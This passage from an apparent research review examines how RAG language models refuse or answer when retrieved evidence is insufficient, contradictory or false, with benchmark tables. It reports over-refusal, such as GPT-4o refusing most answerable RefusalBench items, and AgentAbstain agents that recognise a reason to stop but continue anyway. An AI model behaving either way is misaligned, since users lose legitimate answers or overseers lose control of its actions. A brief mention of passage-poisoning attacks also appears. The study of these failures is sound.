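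The method only decides whether to show the model's answers and does not change them. It therefore works with models that only their developers can retrain, and a hospital and a creative-writing service could use the same model with different thresholds. It needs extra computation to estimate confidence and run a 24-billion-parameter judge for each question.

Joren and colleagues compared the combined method with confidence alone at the same coverage. They summarise the gains in selective accuracy as 2 to 10 points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10 points for Gemma 27B in the range where accuracy was highest, and over 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. The Gemma gain may be imprecise, because accuracy tends to be highest when a system answers few questions. At 20% coverage, for instance, a 500-question test yields only 100 answers, so a 10-point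 gain means 10 more correct answers.

For Gemma on MuSiQue, adding the sufficiency label brought no gain. The regression gave the label a weight of zero, so the combined method was identical to using confidence alone. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma got so many of these questions wrong that its confidence already identified most of the errors. Gemma answered 23.3% of questions correctly on contexts that the Gemini judge called sufficient and 10.1% on the others, but the label apparently added no information beyond the confidence score. Inaccurate labels are another possible reason, given the Gemini judge's doubtful results on MuSiQue. However, selective generation used FLAMe's labels, and nobody has reported how accurate those were on MuSiQue.

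*When Evidence Conflicts* trains a similar detector without a sufficiency label. The detector is a logistic regression that uses numerical representations of the question and documents, along with several measures of the model's uncertainty. It learns to recognise wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70% confidence, which a threshold on confidence alone would miss.

### Why not refuse whenever the context is insufficient?

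A simpler system could skip the confidence score and refuse to answer whenever the context is labelled insufficient. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o correctly answered about 166 of the 231 questions with sufficient contexts and about 160 of the 269 with insufficient ones. This system would discard those 160 correct answers, nearly half of GPT-4o's total. It would prevent at most 109 wrong answers, and probably fewer, because GPT-4o had already refused some of those questions.

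If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the rule would lower the total score by at least 51 points over the 500 questions. It could raise the score if each wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 points. Even then, a system that also used confidence could keep the answers most likely to be right.

The argument is weaker when every answer needs support from a document. *SURE-RAG* defines risk as the share of answers that the retrieved evidence does not support, so a true but unsupported answer counts as an error. Its risk figures are therefore not comparable with those of Joren and colleagues, even at the same coverage.

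### Training a model to reply "I don't know"

Selective generation adds a filter after the model. Joren and colleagues also tried to teach the model itself to refuse, by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a small open model, on three versions of a 2,000-example training set. The first version kept all the original answers, the second replaced a random 20% of them with "I don't know", and the third did the same for 400 examples that the judge had labelled insufficient. The table adds coverage and selective accuracy, calculated from the published percentages.

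| Test set and model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, not fine-tuned | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 88.2% | 32.7% |
| MuSiQue, original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 100% | 31.4% |
| MuSiQue, random "I don't know" | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 98.8% | 23.3% |
| MuSiQue, "I don't know" if insufficient | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 97.8% | 23.5% |
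| HotpotQA, not fine-tuned | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% | 90.8% | 51.3% |
| HotpotQA, original answers | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% | 100% | 43.4% |
| HotpotQA, random "I don't know" | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% | 99.2% | 41.9% |
| HotpotQA, "I don't know" if insufficient | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% | 98.0% | 42.0% |

On MuSiQue, training on "I don't know" examples was meant to increase refusals but reduced them from 11.8% to about 2% or less. The paper's introduction says that fine-tuning can lead to more refusals and fewer correct answers. This matches the results only when the comparison is with the model fine-tuned on the original answers, which never refused.

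The fine-tuned models answered more questions, and that alone might have lowered their selective accuracy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains how to make such comparisons fair. A model trained to refuse gives a single combination of coverage and risk, while varying a confidence threshold gives a curve. A fair comparison therefore requires adjusting the threshold until both methods have the same coverage and then comparing their risks.

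Joren and colleagues do not report that comparison for Mistral, but simple arithmetic gives a lower bound for the original model. If it had answered more MuSiQue questions to reach 97.8% coverage and got every extra one wrong, its selective accuracy would still have been 29.4%, compared with 23.5% for the model trained to refuse on insufficient contexts. So the training made the model's answers less accurate, whatever its effect on refusals.

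The experiment doesn't show that training cannot work, because it used only one small model and fine-tuning that adjusted few parameters. The results also varied greatly between saved versions of the model. The researchers kept the version with the most correct answers, which may favour versions that seldom refuse. Mishra and colleagues trained models to assess each document before responding and reported much better refusals, although clues in their test may have helped.

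### Full curves and guaranteed error rates

Some recent RAG studies report results across a range of thresholds. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tests CoRM-RAG, a system that includes a model for scoring how safely the retrieved evidence supports a decision. On an adversarially biased test set, CoRM-RAG's accuracy was 52.6% when it answered everything, 62.0% at 80% coverage and 78.0% at 50% coverage. Refusing the questions that a standard relevance scorer rated lowest barely changed accuracy.

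These three points also show the effect of each round of refusals. Out of 100 questions, refusing the 20 with the lowest scores avoids about 17 wrong answers and loses 3 right ones. Refusing the next 30 avoids about 19 wrong answers and loses 11 right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, both rounds are worthwhile, but the second is less efficient.

The same measures can apply to parts of an answer. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that includes or omits each important claim in a medical response separately. On development data, a selector that used only thresholds included 98.7% of these claims, and 4.2% of the included claims lacked support. The full selector included 96.2%, and 1.0% of the included claims lacked support. Lower coverage cannot explain the whole improvement, because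 if the threshold selector had reached 96.2% by dropping only unsupported claims, about 1.7% of its remaining claims would still have lacked support.

A curve describes past results, but an operator may want assurance about future questions. Risk measured on only a few answers can be badly misleading. In the ten-question example, three correct answers out of three are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate as high as 63%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take 59 correct answers in a row.

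Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore use this upper limit to choose the threshold. Their algorithm sorts labelled examples by confidence and calculates the upper limit on the error rate at a series of thresholds, correcting for having tried several. It looks for the threshold at which the classifier answers the most examples while the limit stays below the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they set a target of 1% error with 99.9% confidence. The resulting classifier answered 78.6% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92% on those it answered.

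*COIN* (2025) applies the same principle to question answering, with an upper limit on the error rate among the questions answered. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for any uncertainty score. Its method selects the highest uncertainty threshold at which the upper limit on the error rate still meets the target, so that the system refuses no more often than necessary.

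Another standard technique, conformal risk control, does not apply directly to selective risk because its usual guarantee requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk can both rise and fall, as it does between the fourth and sixth of the ten questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) adapts the technique with a weaker guarantee that holds in the limit as the set of labelled questions grows.

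All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. In a RAG system, the contexts have to be similar too. If the operator replaces the retriever or adds documents to the collection, the old threshold may no longer keep the error rate within the guaranteed limit, and the operator has to set it again with newly retrieved contexts.

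## How often do models refuse when retrieval leaves them short of evidence?

Joren and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on their 115 hand-labelled questions. The models refused between 50% and 73% of the time when the context was insufficient, and between 2% and 11% of the time when it was sufficient.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Refused | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Refused | Wrong |
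|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did almost equally well with sufficient contexts, but on the 52 insufficient ones Gemini gave 21 wrong answers and GPT-4o gave 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most careful of the five models with sufficient contexts, refusing 7 of 63 questions and answering 2 wrongly. With insufficient contexts it gave 19 wrong answers, more than twice as many as GPT-4o. The refusal rates are imprecise because the set is small, with 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 63% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48% to 74% for GPT-4o.

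Every model in the table refused more often than it answered wrongly when the context was insufficient. Yet Joren and colleagues conclude that models without sufficient context "tend to hallucinate more than they abstain", especially on multi-hop questions. They base this on their three larger test sets, where the Gemini judge labeled whether the context was sufficient. The next table shows the share of correct answers on those sets.

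| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

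In every case, models answered more questions correctly when the context was sufficient, by 12 to 48 percentage points. Gemma did far better on HotpotQA than on the other two datasets, which Joren and colleagues attribute to HotpotQA's shorter contexts.

GPT-4o correctly answered 59.5% of the HotpotQA questions with insufficient contexts, so it refused at most 40.5% of them. In the hand-labelled set, it refused 61.5%. Those questions were chosen to depend on their contexts, so a model can answer fewer of them from memory. A refusal rate measured on one set of questions can therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

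### Do documents make models refuse less?

Joren and colleagues report that models refused less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They do not name the dataset beside these figures, but it is probably FreshQA, because they report elsewhere that Gemini's refusal rate on FreshQA without documents was 100%.

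The refusal rates with documents cannot all cover the whole of FreshQA. With documents, Claude answered about 64% of all FreshQA questions correctly and GPT-4o about 79%, so they refused at most 36% and 21%. If the reported rates come from FreshQA, those for Claude and GPT-4o must describe only the 102 questions with insufficient contexts. Either way, both models refused less often with documents, since these limits are well below their refusal rates without documents.

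A fall in refusals can be reasonable. FreshQA asks about facts that change, so a model has good reason to refuse without documents and to answer once it has the right ones. The concern is that wrong answers might replace refusals. Joren and colleagues also tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with and without documents. The table gives the changes in percentage points when documents were added.

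| Model and test set | Refused | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | −22.8 | +16.8 | +6.0 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | −16.6 | +18.0 | −1.4 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | −18.0 | +22.2 | −4.2 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | +1.6 | +14.6 | −16.2 |

Wrong answers increased in only one of the four cases, and even in that case, an increase in correct answers matched most of the drop in refusals. The prompts for Mistral invited "I don't know" both with and without documents, so a change in instructions does not explain its results.

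The table combines sufficient and insufficient contexts. For insufficient contexts alone, Rashtchian and Juan give a more worrying example. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. These percentages fit the MuSiQue sample, where they would be 51 of all 500 questions and 183 of the 277 whose contexts the judge labelled insufficient. If they come from that sample, the two figures cover different sets of questions. Many of those 277 contexts probably did contain the answer, so Gemma may have misread good evidence in some of the 183 cases.

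### Why were so many answers right without sufficient context?

Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude answered between 33% and 61% of the questions correctly when the judge labelled the context insufficient. (Joren and colleagues give the range as 35% to 62%.) The researchers read these correct answers and identified eight types.

| Type | How the model can be right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | A guess is right about half the time | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? |
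| Limited choice | A guess has a fair chance | Which of two bands has more members? |
| Missing link | It infers a connection that the context leaves out | *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series |
| Missing fact | It adds a fact from memory | The role that an actress listed in the context played in another series |
| Too many steps | It completes a long chain of reasoning | Comparing lists of cycling races and winners |
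| Ambiguous question | It guesses the intended meaning | Who is the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*? |
| Rating error | The judge mislabelled the context, or the grader accepted a wrong answer | |
| Known without documents | It learned the answer in training | |

Whether the model should have refused depends on the type. A model that guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question should still have refused, though the guess did no harm. For the cycling lists and some of the rating errors, the context may have been sufficient, in which case the model had no reason to refuse.

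Joren and colleagues believe that answers known without documents explain most of the 35 to 62%, but they do not count the answers of each type. A rough calculation for GPT-4o on HotpotQA supports this explanation. The model answered 48.0% of all the questions correctly without documents. At that rate, it would have known the answers to about 129 of the 269 questions with insufficient contexts, and it answered about 160 of the 269 correctly. The number it knew is probably lower than 129, since these questions tend to be more obscure. Judge errors would account for only a small part of the rest, because at the error rates from the hand-labelled set, about 15 of the 269 contexts were really sufficient.

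### When irrelevant documents cause refusals

By contrast, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that irrelevant documents made models refuse more often, even on questions they could answer without help.

The researchers used Qwen and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters and simple factual questions that can be answered from a single document. They first sampled 16 answers to each question without documents and sorted the questions by how reliably the model got them right. They then asked again with ten passages, of which either none or one supported the answer. The irrelevant passages came from a search for text similar to the question, so they were not obviously off topic.

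The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions, as counts calculated from the published rates. "Known" questions are those the model usually answered correctly without documents.

| Context | Known (152): correct | Refused | Wrong | Not known (148): correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 0 | 33 | 1 | 8 | 139 |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 22 | 54 | 76 | 10 | 55 | 83 |
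| One supporting, nine irrelevant | 150 | 0 | 2 | 109 | 0 | 39 |

With ten irrelevant passages, the model lost 97 of its 119 correct answers on known questions. It refused 54 of those questions and answered the other 43 wrongly. It refused 36% of known questions and 37% of unknown ones, so refusal had little to do with whether a question was known. With one supporting passage, it never refused.

Zhou and colleagues call the 54 refusals of known questions "over-refusal". By the definition of sufficient context, these refusals are correct, because none of the ten passages supported an answer. The two views differ on whether a model should answer from memory when its documents are insufficient. If it should not, the model's main fault was that it refused only 109 of 300 questions.

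The researchers also trained the model to refuse, using two methods. R-tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to training questions it had answered wrongly. In-context fine-tuning also adds passages to the training prompts. One version used only irrelevant passages, and its target was the right answer if the model could already give it and "I don't know" otherwise.

| Model | Ten irrelevant passages: known refused (of 152) | Known correct (of 152) | Not known refused (of 148) | One supporting passage: refused (of 300) | Correct (of 300) |
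|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54 | 22 | 55 | 0 | 259 |
| R-tuning | 103 | 21 | 112 | 21 | 238 |
| In-context fine-tuning, irrelevant passages | 41 | 87 | 86 | 69 | 193 |

R-tuning made the model refuse far more questions of every kind. In-context fine-tuning worked better when the passages were irrelevant. The model refused fewer known questions and more unknown ones, and it recovered many of its correct answers. But the training also taught it to disregard useful evidence. When the context included a supporting passage, the trained model refused 69 questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 86% to 64%.

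The published overall accuracy for that last case, 78.7%, hides many unnecessary refusals. It counts 43 of the 69 refusals as proper because the model did not know those answers beforehand, even though a passage now supplied them. Zhou and colleagues advise caution in reading refusal scores when supporting evidence is present. Other versions, trained with supporting passages and no "I don't know" targets, never refused in any of the three conditions.

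A rule applied after training did better than training alone. The rule compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages to decide whether to rely on memory, use the passages or refuse. With ten irrelevant passages, adding it to the in-context model raised the share of correct answers and proper refusals from 62.0% to 72.9%. Refusals of known questions fell from 27% to 18%. The drawback is that the system must sample answers both with and without the passages.

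### Do the two findings conflict?

The findings are compatible because the models had very different refusal rates without documents. The three large models refused between 34% and 100% of the questions that Joren and colleagues used for the comparison. Qwen refused fewer than 3% of its questions, so its rate could hardly fall. Mistral started at only 7.6% on HotpotQA, and it too refused slightly more often with documents.

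The contexts also differed. The judge labelled 77% of the FreshQA contexts sufficient, and many of the others were partly useful. In the condition that produced the refusals, Zhou and colleagues removed all support for the answer. When they restored one supporting passage, refusals disappeared, which agrees with the low refusal rates on sufficient contexts in the 2024 results.

Different prompts may also explain some of the contrast. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, a 2026 paper on systems that force a model to abstain, tested GPT-4o on 100 questions without any context. The model refused none under the basic prompt and all 100 when told to refuse if evidence was missing. GPT-3.5 refused 62 under the same instruction.

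Newer models are sensitive to wording too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how a prompt presented an earlier answer to the question. When the evidence was neutral, presenting it as a confident statement from the assistant lowered the refusal rate of Gemma, Google's open model, by 32 points compared with no such hint. Presenting it as the claim of an insistent user raised the refusal rate of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, by 41 points. This increase is harder to interpret, because the user asked the model to confirm the claim and the evaluators counted "I can't confirm that" as a refusal. Nemotron, an Nvidia model, hardly ever refused under any wording.

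### Have models improved since 2024?

The closest recent test on naturally missing evidence is Do Rosario and colleagues' comparison of commercial products. Their collection could not answer 18 of the questions because the web pages they had gathered for them turned out not to contain the answers. They tested each product three times on each of these questions, for 54 trials per product.

| Product and model | Refused | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
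|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 42 (78%) | 6 | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 (83%) | 6 | 3 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 1 (2%) | 33 | 20 |

The Gemini product answered almost everything, although its prompt included an instruction to decline when the documents did not help. More than half of its answers were true, but it was wrong in 37% of the trials. The other two products refused about four times in five, and the difference between them is too small to interpret with only 18 questions. CustomGPT.ai, whose employees ran the study, did not receive the instruction to decline.

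The OpenAI and Claude-based products refused more often here than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the 2024 hand-labelled set. That is encouraging, but the questions, prompts and search systems differed. All three products also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

Some of the refusals may have been easy, since 258 of CustomGPT.ai's 289 refusals on questions the collection could answer came when its search returned no sources. An empty result is easier to detect than a passage that is on topic but incomplete. When the products answered these questions wrongly, CustomGPT.ai had sources 98% of the time and Gemini had them 100% of the time.

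*AgentAbstain* (2026) ran GPT-4o and newer models on the same tasks, which allows a more direct comparison over time. The tasks test whether an AI agent holds back when it discovers a reason to stop partway through its work, so they are only indirectly relevant to RAG. GPT-4o succeeded in 57.0% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 67.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 79.4%. Progress was uneven, since the older GPT-5 scored 73.2%, above GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.5 scored only 48.5%. The most common failure was to recognize the reason to stop but continue anyway, which happened in 32.3% of GPT-4o's runs and 17.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

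The same gap between noticing and refusing appears in question answering. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gave frontier models questions that lacked necessary details. The models refused only 18.6 to 41.4% of these questions, although they did well on the solvable versions. A reasoning model may recognise that information is missing and still give a definite answer. Reinforcement learning increased both recognition and refusal but left a gap between the two.

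A model that refuses more often does not necessarily have better judgement. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asked eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, refusal rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The test removes an answer option instead of a document, but it illustrates why a high refusal rate should be compared with the rate on answerable questions.

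### Refusals when the evidence is there

False refusal rates also vary widely between models in RAG tests. On the 54 LIT-RAGBench questions with sufficient contexts, Itai and colleagues found average rates of 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini, 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude refused 20 of the questions in English but only 8 in Japanese. The invented facts are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the language or the translation.

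Small models can have trouble even when retrieval appears to have succeeded. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models a passage that contained the expected answer. Qwen2.5-7B then gave exactly that answer on only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer without the passage. Refusals made up 20% of the failures for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 7% for the 3-billion model and 24% for the 7-billion model, or roughly 17%, 6% and 18% of all questions. Much more often, the models produced text that had little to do with the passage.

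Some of those refusals were probably justified. Pandey chose passages that contained the answer string, but a passage can contain that string without answering the question. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia, yet 75.6% of the questions had a match, which would be surprising if every match were real evidence. Half of the original questions came from HotpotQA, where one passage is often not enough. Dropping the 15% of passages that scored lowest changed the results by at most one point, but the remaining passages may still have been insufficient. Without a sufficiency label for each passage, the study cannot distinguish justified refusals from refusals made despite sufficient evidence.

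## Does it matter what is wrong with the evidence?

Retrieved documents can omit the answer, disagree about it, or clearly state a wrong one. Ordinary search results mix these failures, so refusal rates measured on them don't show which failures models detect. Two studies examined this by damaging good evidence in controlled ways.

### Six kinds of defect

For RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 instructions for altering a question or its context. Each introduces one of six defects at one of three intensities. A model should still answer after a mild alteration but refuse after a medium or severe one. The table gives shortened examples of the instructions.

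| Defect | Mild: the model should answer | Medium: the model should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the "rate" for student loans? The context gives an interest rate. | What colour is the "seal"? The context mentions a grey harbour seal and a red wax seal. |
| Contradiction | Is the lake over 90 km²? One sentence gives about 100 km² and another 98 km². | When was the treaty signed? An archive says 1918 and a history book 1919. |
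| Missing information | What was the car's top speed? The context no longer mentions its colour. | How much did it cost? The context says "an undisclosed sum". |
| False premise | Who runs InnoTech, "the Google subsidiary"? The context names its chief executive but not Google. | Why did John stop attending meetings? The context says he never attended any. |
| Granularity mismatch | What was total revenue? The context gives two quarters and their total. | What is the company-wide dress code? The context gives the rules of two teams. |
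| Opinion or prediction | Is a feature with 80% adoption common? | Is a $35,000 car expensive? |

Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with one Wikipedia passage. They used only questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly before any alteration. For a harder version, they took 100 questions from GaRAGe, a dataset whose questions need longer answers drawn from several documents. Each came with ten passages, up to five of them relevant.

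Four models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro) wrote the altered versions and then checked them. The test includes only versions that all four approved, which left 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 multi-passage ones. Each original question has about 16 versions, so the items cover fewer topics than the same number of separate questions would.

Requiring unanimous approval was a sensible precaution. On the single-passage version, the models approved 91.0% of their own alterations but 82.1% of one another's, and agreement between checkers was poor (average kappa 0.19). A human expert then reviewed 180 items from each version and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the multi-passage ones. Some of the rejected items may have had the wrong expected response, which would penalise models for reasonable behaviour.

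### Missing information and granularity mismatch

Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable cases that a model refuses with the right code. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on multiple passages, where DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 47.4%. Both were among the four models that had approved the items, which may have helped them, although the other two, GPT-4o and Nova Pro, did not lead on either set. The tests ran in June and July 2025, so newer models may do better.

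Accuracy depended heavily on the type of defect. On single passages, models gave the right code in 76 to 98% of missing-information cases, but no model did so in more than 31.1% of granularity mismatches.

Much of that gap comes from refusals that gave the wrong code. On medium-intensity granularity cases, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right code 25% of the time and the code for missing information about half the time, so it refused at least about three quarters of them. The labels are also debatable. In one severe example, the question asks for the amino acid sequence of a lion's actin, a muscle protein, and the only information in the context is that the lion is a large mammal. The expected code is granularity mismatch, but "missing information" seems at least as accurate.

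A model that uses the missing-information code for nearly everything will also score well on missing-information cases. GPT-4o got 98.2% of these cases right but scored below 52% on every other defect.

When given multiple passages, some models often answered instead of refusing. Nova Premier, another Amazon model, answered 53.7% of the unanswerable questions. With ten passages, a model may overlook the damaged one and answer from another. When the defect was ambiguity, Muhamed and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the generating models to make the ambiguity unavoidable, for example by altering several relevant passages.

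The models' stated confidence would not have helped much in deciding which responses to trust. When asked to rate their confidence, models chose the highest of five levels for 73 to 99% of their responses. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated, but only 68.5% of its responses at that level were correct.

### How often did GPT-4o refuse without good reason?

GPT-4o's false refusal rate of 62.8% on single passages was measured on mildly altered questions. The model had answered all 100 original questions correctly, which was a condition for including them. When acting as a checker, it had also judged each mildly altered question answerable, although checkers could see the original question and answer.

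Some of these refusals are defensible. The prompt describes a false premise as an assumption that the context contradicts or does not support. In the InnoTech example, the context does not support the claim that Google owns the company, so a model that follows this description literally would refuse. Another mild item calls New York "the capital of Brazil" and asks for its population. The context names Brasília as the capital, but the expected answer is still the population of New York.

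As noted earlier, the published figures imply two different correct refusal rates for GPT-4o, 95.7% and 88.4%. The other results suggest that 88.4% is its refusal rate over all questions. If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, then:

0.957 × u + 0.628 × (1 − u) = 0.884

This gives u = 78%. The paper also reports that 54.1% of GPT-4o's justified refusals had the right code, and that justified refusals with a wrong code made up 34.2% of all its responses. These figures give the same share of unanswerable questions, so 95.7% is probably the correct refusal rate.

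So many of the questions are unanswerable that a model that refused everything would score 0.88 on F1 for refusing. GPT-4o's score works out at about 0.90, mostly from refusing nearly everything. If we average the correct refusal rate with the share of answerable questions that a model does not refuse, GPT-4o scores 66% and OpenAI's o4-mini scores 80%. o4-mini missed 21.5% of necessary refusals but refused only 17.8% of the mild cases.

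GPT-4o was even less selective with multiple passages, refusing roughly 89% of the answerable questions and 94% of the unanswerable ones. These rates are estimates based on Nova Premier's results, which imply that about 70% of the items were unanswerable. That leaves about 450 answerable questions, of which GPT-4o attempted only 49.

### Do longer reasoning and larger models help?

Muhamed and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from 0 to 4,096 tokens on the single-passage items. Its refusal accuracy rose by 0.91 points with 1,024 tokens, but with larger budgets it was at or below its level with no reasoning. The standard error was 1.7 points, so the gain could be chance. Its answer accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.1%. The experiment covered only one model, so it does not rule out a benefit for models with different training.

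Muhamed and colleagues write in the abstract of their March 2026 EACL conference paper that "neither scale nor extended reasoning improves performance". Their results only partly support the claim about scale. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% for the smallest OLMo 2 model (1 billion parameters) to 19.3% for the largest (32 billion). It roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. Only the Qwen 1.5 models stayed low, at under 17% for every size.

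Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, improved OLMo's refusal accuracy at every size. The 7-billion-parameter model gained the most, with its accuracy more than tripling.

### Missing and misleading evidence

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* asks whether models notice a passage that is clear, relevant and wrong. Its GRAB-RAG test gives each question four contexts of five passages:

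- supportive: gold passages only, repeated to fill the five places
- degraded: three places for gold passages and two for hard negatives, which are passages that the retriever ranked highly but that do not contain the answer
- missing: five hard negatives
- misleading: one gold passage with the answer changed, plus four hard negatives.

For example, one question is who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The misleading version of the passage replaces Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. Software chose replacements of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, or shifted years and other numbers. It found an acceptable replacement for 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA.

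The study tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When told to refuse if the context lacked enough information, they answered at most 3% of questions with missing evidence. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered, counting only questions that also had a misleading version.

| Model | Natural Questions: missing | Misleading | HotpotQA: missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
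| Phi-4-mini | 1.0% | 43.1% | 0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 71.3% | 0% | 19.4% |

On average, the models answered 41.6% of the questions that had misleading contexts. Of these 582 answers, 365 (63%) repeated the planted error and only 20 gave the true answer.

The models answered far fewer HotpotQA questions. The paper suggests that a false name disrupts the chain of facts in a multi-hop question, which makes the error easier to detect. Missing evidence may be another reason. A HotpotQA question needs two gold paragraphs, but the misleading context contains one altered gold paragraph and four passages from outside the gold set. For the Radiohead question, a model might receive a false date of birth for Thom Yorke and nothing that identifies him as the band's singer. It could then refuse because evidence is missing, without detecting the false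 date.

The 63% average on Natural Questions is therefore a better estimate of how often these models answer when the documents seem to settle the question but are wrong.

In a sample of 200 replacements, the author judged 13% to be broken, including one that named a brewery as the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia. Restricting the analysis to the replacements that passed this review raised the average answer rate across all the study's prompts and checks only slightly, from 33.0% to 34.1%.

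### Should a model refuse a misleading context?

In GRAB-RAG, refusing to answer from the passage about Anne Archer is correct, but under Joren and colleagues' definition the passage is still sufficient, so refusing is a mistake. The table applies both schemes to the three models' 606 responses to misleading Natural Questions contexts, treating all the contexts as sufficient. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

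| Response | Count | GRAB-RAG | Sufficient-context scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 225 | Correct | False refusal |
| Planted answer | 261 | Failure | Wrong answer |
| Another wrong answer | 111 | Failure | Wrong answer |
| True answer | 9 | Failure | Correct answer |

The same 225 refusals give a correct refusal rate of 37% under GRAB-RAG and a false refusal rate of 37% under the other scheme. Combining refusal rates from the two kinds of test would mix correct refusals with false ones.

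GRAB-RAG's standard is hard to meet because the prompt tells the model to answer using only the provided context and to abstain if the context does not contain enough information. A model that follows both instructions would answer "Anne Archer", which counts as a failure. The paper acknowledges that its prompts are about whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. The results therefore show that telling a model to abstain when evidence is missing does not protect users from false evidence. They are weaker evidence that the models misjudged the context.

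False evidence still matters in practice. The 2021 page that gives eight food allergens has the same effect as an altered passage, although nobody meant it to mislead. An attacker can also plant errors. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* cites an experiment in which adding five crafted passages per question to a document collection produced the attacker's chosen result more than 90% of the time.

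### Checking documents against the model's memory

To detect a false passage, a system needs something to compare it with. GRAB-RAG tries two checks that use the model's memory. In both, the model answers once with the documents, under an explicit instruction to refuse, and once without them. If the model refuses with the documents, the system refuses. Otherwise, the system keeps the answer from the documents if the model has no answer from memory or rates its confidence in the answer from memory below 50 out of 100.

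The first check otherwise compares the two answers and triggers a refusal if they share too few words. The second uses a separate entailment model to test each passage against the answer from memory, and triggers a refusal if any passage contradicts that answer.

The next table compares these checks with prompts alone. "Good answers lost" measures false abstention, the share of questions the model could answer with good evidence but now refuses.

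| Method | Misleading: answered | Supportive: answered | Supportive: good answers lost | Degraded: good answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
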